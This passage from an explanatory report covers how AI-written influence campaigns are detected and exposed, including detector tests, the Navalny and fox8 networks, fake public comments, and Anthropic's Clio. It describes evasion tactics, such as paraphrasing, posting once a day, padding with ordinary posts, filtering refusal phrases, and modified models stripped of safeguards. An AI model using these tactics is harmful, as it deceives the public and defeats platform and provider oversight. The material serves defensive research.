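strength of tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)

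and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. The division matters a lot. Without it, early tests ranked large news channels above the campaign, because outlets that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

### Rewording, waiting and leaving out the link

The table shows each detector's AUC for some of the campaigns. Unless a row shows otherwise, the campaign had ten channels, four campaign posts per channel per day, a claim about a named organisation and no link.

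| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
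| Paraphrases over six hours, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Borrowed voices over six hours, vague claim, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An operator with a language model can easily defeat the first three detectors. Paraphrasing reduces the identical-text detector to chance, staggering the posts does the same to the timing detector, and the link detector finds nothing if there is no link. Some AUC scores are below 0.5 because real channels sometimes copy each other. If every fake channel scored zero for identical text, an AUC of 0.41 would mean that about 18% of the real channels had posted the same text as another channel within an hour.

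The wording detector held up better, but it got worse with fewer channels, more real news and vaguer claims. Surprisingly, it did better when each channel restated a vague claim in its own voice than when each channel paraphrased it. The restatements evidently kept more of the original wording than the paraphrases did. In 3% to 6% of the restated posts, the model had failed to rewrite the text and left the original unchanged, which may have helped the detector a little.

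The meaning detector found every campaign that posted four times a day. Campaigns in both Russian and English were as easy to find as campaigns in one language, and the rush of real posts during the war made hardly any difference. Each test listed as many top-scoring channels as the campaign contained (five, ten or twenty), and on average at least 87% of the listed channels were fake. So, contrary to the usual worry, paraphrasing does not make a campaign invisible if it repeats one message several times a day.

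### Why one post a day is so much harder to find

Cutting the campaign from four posts a day to one reduced fake channels' share of the top ten from 100% to 10% for paraphrases of a vague claim, and from 90% to 3% for vague claims in borrowed voices. Each figure averages three versions of the campaign, so 3% means one fake channel across three lists of ten.

The formula for ties shows why. Suppose each campaign post matches one post in every other fake channel, and ordinary posts match nothing. At four campaign posts a day, each channel publishes 14 posts, so each tie has a strength of 4/14 and a channel's score is 5 × 4/14, or 1.43. At one campaign post a day, the score is 5 × 1/11, or 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the same score for a large group of real channels over one July week, with no campaign present. The median was 0.14, but a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44. On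 these assumptions, a fake channel posting the message four times a day scores about three times that 0.44 threshold, while one posting it once a day would be hard to tell from the most repetitive tenth of real channels.

An analyst with only the AUC could easily miss this. An AUC of 0.94 sounds excellent, but it averages over the whole ranking. Beating the 150th real channel counts for as much as beating the first, although nobody will ever read down to number 150. Imagine two rankings of 195 real channels and ten fake ones:

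- In one, nine fake channels come top and the tenth is below 117 real channels. The AUC is 0.94, and nine of the top ten are fake.
- In the other, twelve real channels come top and all ten fake channels follow directly behind them. The AUC is again 0.94, and none of the top ten is fake.

The quiet campaigns resembled the second ranking. Their channels were more alike than most real channels, but no more alike than the most similar real ones. Average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.32 for the paraphrases and 0.18 for the borrowed voices, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. An analyst could therefore use the detector to choose where to look next, but not as grounds for accusing anyone.

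### Which real channels get flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared errors across political groups by setting each detector's cutoff at the level that caught 80% of the fake channels, then counting how many real channels also exceeded it. The meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for the campaigns with four posts a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in borrowed voices. For that campaign, it flagged 30% of real channels that promote alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence about the fighting, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian ones. It flagged only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli channels.

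Such detectors do not always favour Israeli channels. During the war, the wording detector wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in the data (62.5%), compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages mean little, but the reversal suggests that which group is wrongly flagged more often depends on the detector and the week. According to Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the flagged channels relay the same agencies or echo each other, which is a kind of coordination in the everyday sense but does not require a hidden operator.

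The 16.6% depends on a cutoff that Antonakaki and Ioannidis could put in the right place because they knew where the fake channels were. An analyst looking for an unknown campaign would have to guess the cutoff, and could get a worse result by setting it too high or too low.

### How far the result carries

Several features of the test made detection easier than it would be in practice. One model wrote every campaign, and all the channels in a campaign pushed the same claim at the same scheduled times each day. The ordinary posts responded to headlines mostly from Russian state outlets, so they were probably less varied than a real operator's cover would be. Each fake channel also published only ten ordinary posts a day. By the formula above, a channel that published 45 a day alongside four campaign posts would score about 0.41, lower than the quiet campaign. Nobody tested this among the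 real channels, but it suggests that an operator might be able to hide the message by publishing more ordinary posts, without sending it less often.

Other features make the test hard to compare with real operations. The fake channels had two weeks of history, while real operators often buy or build accounts that are years old. Operators may also employ people and change their methods when a platform removes their accounts. The test never included a quiet campaign during a busy news week, which may well be when an operator would most want to run one.

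All of these scores belong to channels with many posts, but the 200 accounts in the congestion campaign have one post each. The formula gives two such accounts a tie of 1 if their posts match and 0 if they don't, so five matches are enough for the highest possible score. At the match rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed in earlier examples, an ordinary resident's post would match about ten others out of 100,000. Nearly every resident would get the top score, so the ranking would be useless. *TeleTwin* is therefore good evidence about networks of busy accounts but hardly any evidence about crowds of people who each post once.

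### When a model writes the background too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram. They replayed the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels and had the Qwen model play 100 others. In each session, the model received a channel's description, eight of its real posts as examples and up to twelve recent messages, then wrote new posts or forwarded some of those messages. No prompt mentioned that a war had started. Even so, the daily number of simulated posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model that posted more whenever official channels did. But on the first day of the June war, the simulated number rose 2.2-fold, while the real one rose 10.6-fold.

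Every detector failed when a model wrote every message. The meaning detector had picked out the paraphrase campaign perfectly among real channels, but here its AUC on that campaign was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. The wording detector did about as badly, and the other three were at chance or below. At the cutoff that caught 80% of the fake channels, the meaning detector also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

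The fake channels now posted as often as the channels they imitated, an average of 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. As the calculation above suggests, this alone would have made them much harder to find. The bigger change was that simulated channels had a median score of 6.1 even without a campaign, about 40 times the 0.14 of the corresponding real channels. A score of 6.1 means that a typical channel's strongest ties averaged 1.2, or more than one matching pair for every post, so a coordination detector would flag the whole simulated platform as a campaign.

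The score counts pairs of posts above a strict similarity cutoff, and a modest rise in average similarity can push many more pairs over it, so the figure of 40 doesn't mean that the posts were 40 times as similar. If similarities follow a bell curve and the cutoff is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, raising the average by one standard deviation produces 22 times as many matches. Part of the excess also came from the subject matter. The simulated channels wrote about the conflict roughly twice as often as the real ones, and doubling every channel's share of posts on one subject quadruples the number of pairs on that subject, which could account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about ten presumably comes from a single model producing similar posts about the same headlines.

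On a real platform, people would use many different models and write plenty of posts themselves. Davey and colleagues found that answers from different models resemble each other less than answers from one model do, so the simulation is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The mismatch is still a serious problem for researchers, who might otherwise test their detectors on simulated platforms because the real ones won't share data. This detector worked well on real channels despite failing in the simulation, and others might do the same.

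The simulation, unlike the tests on real data, could also show how ordinary channels respond to a campaign. In some runs, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let simulated ordinary channels see the campaign's posts. Those channels almost never forwarded the posts, but they restated the claims in posts of their own, 46 times in one run of the paraphrase campaign and 31 times in the other. When no ordinary channel could see the campaign, none restated its claims. If real people behave similarly, a successful campaign will lead people who sincerely believe its claims to write posts that resemble its own.

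Antonakaki and Ioannidis add that ordinary channels that restated a claim were among those most likely to be mistaken for campaign members. Their numbers support this only weakly. In each paraphrase run, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 ordinary channels that had restated a claim, but it flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so about eight of the 15 would have been flagged by chance.

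### Scoring real channels with no planted campaign

Some studies measure similarity on real platforms without planting anything. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, the earlier study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, covers 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. It describes each source's editorial stance or focus but doesn't label whether any source took part in a campaign, so its scores can rank the sources but can't be used to check whether the ranking is right.

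IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel that collects news from elsewhere, came first for four of the six political events in the study. It had the narrowest vocabulary, posted in bursts, and shared the most phrasing with other channels. This may be a sign of coordination, but it is also what one would expect from any channel that relays other people's reports as they come in. Intelligence collectors were among the real channels that the detectors in *TeleTwin* flagged most often by mistake.

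Rybar's last place in the ranking for all six events is easier to explain. It writes in Russian, so it could share almost no phrases with the English-language channels, whatever the topic. Its posts also scored as more varied in vocabulary, probably because Russian nouns and verbs take many forms and a simple count treats each form as a different word. The combined score therefore largely reflects the channel's language. An operator could lower the score by translating half of the posts, although translation did not defeat the multilingual embeddings in *TeleTwin*.

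The scores rose most sharply around individual diplomatic events, with three channels exceeding 0.55 at once during talks between the United States, Ukraine and Russia. Either a campaign or a press conference could cause such a spike. The comparison across platforms is also more limited than the title suggests, because searches for four of the six events returned no Reddit posts. The study has no labels for authorship or coordination, so it is best read as a way to choose which channels to investigate.

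### Pooling detector scores by user, time and topic

In *TeleTwin*, a simple classifier that looked at runs of characters, rather than at similarity between posts, could separate the simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. The fair baseline is 0.66 rather than 0.5, because even real posts from a few months earlier differ from later ones. The classifier's result suggests that Antonakaki and Ioannidis might have found some of their quiet campaigns by style, although they did not test this.

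Grimme (2026) uses this kind of evidence in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*. Grimme generated messages with GPT, mixed them into streams of real posts, and compared several detectors that score one message at a time. The best was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often retrain as a classifier. Grimme then pooled the scores by user, by time window and by topic, which recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

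How the analyst groups posts determines which campaigns can be found. Suppose a detector flags 5% of human posts and 70% of campaign posts, and people write 1,000 posts in an hour. The analyst should expect about 50 false flags, give or take seven. A campaign that adds 100 posts in that hour adds about 70 flags, which easily stands out. One that adds ten posts adds about seven flags, which is within the normal variation. If the congestion campaign spread its 200 posts over two weeks, it would average less than one an hour, and grouping by time would not reveal it.

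Grouping by topic does much better in that case. If residents write 2,000 posts about the charge over the two weeks, the expected number of false flags is 100, give or take ten, and the campaign adds another 140. But the analyst would see the same increase without a campaign if the detector flagged 12% of human posts about the charge instead of 5%. That could happen if many residents quoted a press release, or if some used a chatbot to tidy their sentences.

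The last part of Grimme's study applies the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and finds growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and new topics. The main difficulty is that these data contain no planted campaigns, so there is no way to check how much of that activity belonged to covert campaigns. Many ordinary people started writing with AI in the same period. Official campaigns did too, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that their use of it is rising and often undisclosed. Publishing AI-written text on a candidate's official web page does not involve posing as many voters. The 2026 paper sensibly uses pooled scores to report totals across periods, states and types of candidate rather than to judge single documents.

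Another approach is to look for coordination first. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), Cinus, Minici and colleagues linked accounts through shared web addresses and similar text before the same election. They then ran a detector for AI-written text to compare the coordinated accounts' posts with everyone else's. In their validation data, between 87% and 97% of the posts the detector flagged were AI-written. Even if the detector did worse on live posts, its mistakes could only give a wrong impression of how the network wrote its posts, because accounts were linked before the detector was used.

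How well pooling works also depends on whether the detector was trained on text from a model like the operator's. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), which looks for AI-made content on X during the 2024 election, began with an existing classifier trained on 8,000 election claims from people and from Llama, Falcon and Mistral. The training data contained nothing from GPT, Claude or Gemini, perhaps the models an operator was most likely to use, so the study had to extend it. Dawkins and colleagues assume a harder case, in which operators adapt a model to the platform's style and keep it private, so defenders cannot train on its output. This seems realistic for a well-funded campaign.

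On posts from such models, off-the-shelf detectors were right at most 52% of the time. At 52% accuracy, if scores follow a bell curve, an analyst would need to pool scores from about 1,100 independent posts from one source to bring the error rate down to 5%. If a detector does no better than guessing, pooling its scores doesn't help. Grimme's tests with GPT therefore show that pooling can work when the detector suits the model, but not how often a detector will suit the model.

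### Phishing emails and fake reviews

Phishing seems a natural place for such tests, because criminals send it and security companies collect it in bulk. *SoK*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, surveys 56 studies of AI-written phishing and tests ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on emails generated by different methods. The studies of defences cover topics such as writing style, machine-learning classifiers, and groups of AI agents that inspect an email's text, links and headers. Going by the survey's descriptions, none of these studies aims to group AI-written emails into campaigns.

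That is unfortunate because phishing differs from political posts in ways that could make detection easier or harder. Several methods in the survey give a model details about the target, such as their profile or employer. Each email then contains facts that no other email in the campaign shares, so its embedding will probably be farther from the others. Other methods rewrite the finished email until a filter accepts it.

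Chen and colleagues, however, describe a typical phishing email as having an invented situation, a request for some action, a reason to hurry and a means of taking the action, often a link. A model can reword the first three endlessly, but the link still has to lead to something the criminal controls. Xie and colleagues used links to find thousands of botnet campaigns in 2006 and 2007 when the text varied too much to match. The same approach should probably work on AI-written emails, but that is a guess until somebody tests it on a planted campaign.

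Pooled scores look less promising here. The survey quotes an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. If that is even roughly right, a high score for AI writing would barely help distinguish one gang's emails from another's, though it might still help distinguish phishing from ordinary mail in an office where few people write with AI.

For fake reviews, the closest evidence is still the Trustpilot study by Lerman and colleagues. The study had no labelled fakes, so it could not measure how many fakes a detector would catch or how many honest reviewers it would wrongly flag. A better test would plant AI-written reviews among the real ones for a single restaurant or shop, with each fake reviewer posting only once. That would test the detectors that did well in *TeleTwin* without the long posting histories they relied on.

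## What has exposed real AI-written campaigns?

Investigators of real campaigns, unlike researchers who plant their own, have only the evidence the operator left behind. In the best-documented cases, the first clue was usually a mistake by the operator or a suspicious number of messages. Similar text tended to help later, if at all, by showing investigators where else to look.

### Refusal messages

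In September 2023, the X account of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny posted about his treatment in prison. More than a week later, an account called "Nikki", with a photo of a young woman, replied that it could not fulfil the request because of OpenAI's policy on hate speech and harassment. Someone had evidently asked ChatGPT for an attack on Navalny and posted its refusal without reading it.

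In *Hey, fellow humans!*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Thomas (2023) started from that reply and found a network of at least 64 accounts. Most of their posts attacked Navalny and his associate Maria Pevchikh, and from late September the accounts posed as ordinary Americans. Thomas found the other accounts through their posting patterns and their shared vocabulary, topics and hashtags. The hashtags were the best textual clue because few people outside the campaign used them, so unconnected people would rarely have matched on them by chance.

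The posts also looked much stranger when read together. Thomas shows a reply that could pass for a real person's on its own but looks faintly robotic among other replies from the network. Many posts used cooking metaphors for no obvious reason, and several included stereotypes about the writer's supposed home state, such as comparisons involving gumbo.

The accounts' histories supported the link. Most accounts in one group were created in 2010 and 2011 but had been silent until the summer of 2023, while those in the other group were created in September 2023. Typically 56 accounts were active from Monday to Thursday, 45 on Fridays and seven to nine on weekend days. The creation dates are more independent evidence than the posting patterns, which Thomas had partly used to choose the accounts. The busiest hours matched office hours in Moscow but also roughly matched those in Kyiv, and Thomas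 did not name an operator.

The accounts posted identical or nearly identical messages, the easiest kind to match, until the operators switched to ChatGPT in late September. ISD found the campaign only after the switch, through the refusal. The copied posts had been public for weeks, but they would have helped only an investigator who was already looking at replies to Navalny and Pevchikh.

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) looked for refusals by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was poor evidence, because they judged that 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers.

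Researchers noticed that accounts that looked automated repeatedly linked to three suspicious websites, including fox8.news, which had no connection to the legitimate news site fox8.com. They then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites and named them the fox8 botnet. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

The follow network provided the best confirmation. On average, 13.7 other members followed each account, and the number varied far less than follower counts normally do. Members also replied to each other much more than chance would explain. A random pair of members had a 0.2% chance of being linked by a reply, compared with 0.016% for a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase. Those other accounts are a sensible baseline because they at least shared an interest in AI.

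Similar wording played almost no part in this case beyond the phrase that started the search. The shared links and the follow network would have been just as visible if every post had been unique. Yang and Menczer also tried the leading detectors of the time that judge one output at a time, but these could not reliably tell the bots from people.

### The same praise in different words

By 2025, operators were using models to avoid the repetition that had once made networks easy to find. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised figures in the second Trump administration. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, often within 5 to 15 minutes. Each reply was worded slightly differently, but the same adjectives recurred. Replies about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, frequently called her both "honest" and "transparent".

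Those adjectives are weak evidence on their own. Genuine supporters of a press secretary are quite likely to call her honest, and Alethea doesn't report how often they did. A fair comparison would have used replies to the same posts from unconnected supporters.

The stronger evidence came from the accounts. Most were created in batches on the same dates, and Alethea found no news event big enough to explain the surges. Many used pictures taken from real people's profiles or stock photo sites, and a few used the same picture as another account in the network. They posted mainly during working hours on weekdays. X suspended at least 70 of them during the investigation, but Alethea could not identify the operator.

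At least one account also posted what looked like a model's error message. Alethea got an identical message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is reasonable evidence that the operator used Gemini for some of the posts. Alethea also quotes Gemini as saying that the text sounded like a Google model, but this is very little extra evidence because a model can't reliably recognise its own output.

Alethea sells software for detecting such networks, so it benefits if customers believe AI has made these networks harder to detect. But it admits that rewording made this network harder for its own software to find. The software detected coordination mainly from account details and posting behaviour.

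Alethea did not report whether comparing meanings would have linked the reworded posts. It contrasts them with identical posts, which its software matches easily. The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, and the meaning detector in *TeleTwin* had difficulty at that rate. However, the planted channels in that study hid their daily message among ordinary posts, while the accounts in Alethea's network posted little besides political replies, so a detector based on meaning might have done fairly well on them.

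Some of the accounts contradicted each other. Some praised the television host Rachel Maddow, others attacked her, and at least one did both. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a cluster of about 140 accounts split, some defending the decision and others attacking it.

Alethea thinks the model's output followed the news instead of a script. The operator might also have wanted to inflame both sides, or have rented the accounts to different customers. The posts don't show which explanation is right. An analyst who looked for many accounts pushing one opinion might have found half the cluster and treated the other half as its opponents. The ISD network posed a milder version of this problem, because a few of its posts supported Navalny. Creation dates and reused pictures can link accounts even when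 they post opposing opinions.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Public comments are harder to investigate than social media accounts, because each person may write only once. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

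The number of emails first made staff suspicious, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The wording may have contributed too. An agency spokesperson told Planning Magazine, for its article *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that an internal review had examined language patterns and metadata before staff contacted any senders. The spokesperson did not describe the patterns, so we can't tell whether they involved similarity between emails.

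Other clues were more concrete. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reports that several messages appeared to be from different people but came from one email address belonging to CiviClick, an advocacy software company. Another email thanked the agency's head, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

The organisers had advertised their success, so nobody needed to analyse the text to identify them. Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California* is a sponsored interview with Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive. Clevinger said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people, generated over 20,000 messages, and used personalised messages where most platforms use form letters. The Los Angeles Times confirmed CiviClick's role through public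 records and agency staff.

It remained unclear whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them. The agency contacted 172 of them, and of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, adds that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reached four more people, all of whom denied sending anything.

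Seven denials are enough to justify an investigation, but not to estimate how common the problem was. Even if the agency's five replies were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the senders being unaware of the letters. The replies probably weren't a random sample, since people who are surprised to see their name on a letter may be more likely to answer. Some people might also have forgotten a form they filled in months earlier.

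The agency could get a much better estimate by contacting about 3,400 people. At the same response rate, that would yield about 100 replies and narrow the random error to about ten percentage points either way. Phone calls might also reduce the bias by reaching people who ignore emails. In March 2026, Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" way to check the comments.

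CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. It says its AI tools help real people personalise their comments, for instance by asking how a tax increase would affect their budget and tailoring an email to the answer. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used those tools in this campaign. The headline on the reprinted investigation calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says AI's role is unclear.

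If Clevinger is right, this was not an AI-written campaign, but the question of consent would be just as serious. Text similarity can't show whether people consented, just as it couldn't for the form letters in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding.

The agency has not concluded that AI wrote the comments, and said it had received too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local elected officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one. Takemura reported in March that no formal investigation had begun, and there appears to have been no official finding of fraud as of December 2026.

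One state senator proposed a bill that would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Agencies would still have to identify those comments, and they could ignore a sincere letter because a resident had used a chatbot to improve it.

### People who never sent the letters

Similar campaigns elsewhere were also exposed mainly by the people whose names or opinions they used. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against rules on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the letters.

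Green also used lobbying disclosures to show that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rules. Comparing the letters for similarity could not have revealed that payment. The council did not answer questions about how it spent the money.

Planning Magazine reports that county commissioners in North Carolina first suspected a larger campaign when they received a series of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two commissioners had to reply to the apparent senders to learn that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. According to Takemura, CiviClick's role in producing these emails has also come under scrutiny. The commissioners noticed the similarity by reading their mail, which is much easier for a county official with one inbox than for a platform with millions of posts.

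Ashley Smith, a resident of Knoxville, Tennessee, exposed another campaign after being asked to send one of its messages. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted her asking her to support licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock, and offered to help her write to officials with AI. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that Smith noticed the tool would supply text only if she said she supported the cameras. The group says on its website that it designed and ran the campaign independently, and that Flock contributed its experience of public safety technology.

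*Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) describes a worse failure in the same group's campaign for a merger of two film companies. Antell, who opposes the merger, entered a statement against it, and the tool replaced it with a letter in favour. A spokesperson for the group conceded that this "should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. Comparing the letters might have shown that they came from one tool, but it could not have shown that one of them reversed its sender's opinion.

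### Agents and platform claims

The latest reports describe campaigns in which AI agents run the accounts as well as write the posts. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks with little supervision, such as opening an account and posting from it. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation into thousands of fake accounts run by agents on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. According to US officials, the operators used Chinese open-weight models that they had modified to get around safeguards.

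US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. For the Chinese and Iranian groups, the public case consists of what those officials and experts have said. They may have excellent evidence they can't release, such as intercepted messages. But the Jerusalem Post's summary doesn't explain how they linked the accounts, so we can't tell from it whether similarities in the text helped them do so.

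One of the Israeli cases has better evidence because the company confirmed much of it. The investigation found that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts that posted about Israel's coming election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 worked.

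Sellek disputes the purpose of the accounts. IntelEye says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and denies running influence campaigns. The admission establishes that one operator controlled the accounts and that a model ran them, but not that the operator meant to influence the election. If IntelEye published the posts, other researchers could test detectors on a real network with a known operator. The test would be especially useful because the accounts took both sides.

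In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that only 200 of them had posted about AI data centres in the United States. Their posts argued, for instance, that data centres raise household electricity bills. X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the rest were doing.

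X can see information that outsiders can't, such as which accounts log in from the same device, so the claim may well be correct. But nobody outside the company can check it or use it to judge a detection method. X described the debate about data centres as legitimate, and plenty of real people complain about their electricity bills. Two hundred accounts making that complaint would look much like the 200 supporters of the congestion charge. If X published a sample of the posts alongside comparable posts from ordinary users, outsiders could at least see whether the campaign's wording stood out.

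OpenAI had described a similar operation two months earlier, after banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. It had evidence that readers of the posts could not see, including the language in which the operators wrote their prompts.

### The campaigns nobody found

These cases are a poor sample of AI-written campaigns. Many became public because an operator made a mistake, boasted about the result or used the name of someone who objected. Thomas acknowledges that ISD could identify the Navalny network because it was crude and its operators made easily avoidable mistakes. An operator can keep most refusal messages out of posts by filtering for a few stock phrases.

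The fox8 botnet is an example of how strong this selection can be. Yang and Menczer found 9,112 accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, and 7,972 of them were not in the botnet. The remaining 1,140 made up the whole botnet, so every account in it must have posted the phrase. The study therefore misses any accounts under the same operator that never posted it.

Many accounts that did make the mistake also went unexplained. A hand-checked sample of 100 suggests that 24% of the 9,112 accounts, or about 2,200, were bots. Roughly 1,000 of those would be outside fox8, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,900. These accounts did not share the three websites that linked the fox8 accounts.

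Large campaigns are also more likely to leak an error message. At 390 posts a day, Alethea's network would have posted about 35,000 times in 90 days, and Alethea reports finding at least one leaked error message. If one post in 35,000 contains a leak on average, a campaign of that size has a 63% chance of leaking at least once. The 200 congestion posts would have a chance of about 0.6%. The true rate could be higher, since Alethea may have missed some leaks, and it will differ between models and operators. But if the rate is anywhere near this low, small campaigns will rarely expose themselves this way.

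Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns have careless operators and 80 have careful ones. Half of the careless operators expose themselves, and none of the careful ones do. A similarity detector would catch 90% of the careless campaigns but only 20% of the careful ones. Researchers would know of only the ten exposed campaigns, and when they tested the detector on those, it would catch nine, or 90%. Across all 100 campaigns, it would catch 18 careless ones and 16 careful ones, or 34%.

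Selection can also make similarity look less useful than it is. An analyst might correctly identify a careful campaign from its wording alone but be unable to prove it without a refusal message, shared websites, or access to the platform's login data. The case would then never join the list of known campaigns. Thomas expected that researchers would often strongly believe they had found an AI-run network but be unable to confirm it. The scarcity of known cases that began with similar text is therefore only weak evidence that the method fails.

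A platform could measure this properly by choosing discussions at random and running a similarity detector on them. Staff would then check the login records of the flagged accounts and of a random sample of unflagged ones. Only the unflagged sample could show how many campaigns the detector had missed, and it would have to be large. Staff would need to check about 3,000 unflagged accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that belonged to a campaign, if one in 1,000 did.

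## What can the company running the model see?

The 200 posts about the congestion charge appear under 200 public accounts, but they may all have come from one account with the provider, the company that runs the model. If the operator typed "write twenty posts supporting the charge, each from a different resident", the provider has the instruction, the posts and the requesting account in a single record. It can read in the prompt that the posts belong together, which a moderator would have to infer from their wording.

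An operator can make detection harder by opening many accounts and asking for one post in each conversation. The provider then has a problem similar to the moderator's, because it must find a few hundred unremarkable requests scattered among millions.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns across conversations with Claude without having staff read them all. (Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.) It works in four steps:

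1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. For the congestion campaign, the answer might be "write a social media post supporting a city congestion charge".
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. The analyst chooses how many clusters to make, and the software places that many centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
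4. Claude reads a sample from each cluster, gives it a title and a summary, and helps arrange the clusters into broader groups for analysts to browse.

The first step makes Clio hard to evade by rewording. A worried parent's post and an impatient passenger's post may have little in common, but the summaries of the requests would be nearly identical. But a real resident's request for help with a post would also get the same summary. Another drawback is that k-means puts every conversation in some cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

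When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the software discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. The safety version skips both filters because a small cluster from a few accounts may be what investigators want to find. It also lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster to the accounts behind it.

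### Spam that broke no rule in any one conversation

In 2024, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes them as automated accounts that used similar prompt structures to produce spam meant to raise websites in search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, because anyone may ask for keywords. But the rules also prohibit coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts after investigating them further.

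In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple text matching would have missed several of the networks that Clio found.

Similar prompts don't prove that a single operator is behind them, because people copy prompts from websites, and 200 students may all ask for help with the same essay. Neither description of the spam case gives the number of accounts or explains what else linked them, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. Still, similarity started this investigation, whereas most of the campaigns that outsiders exposed were found through an operator's mistake or a suspicious number of messages.

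### What the validation figures measure

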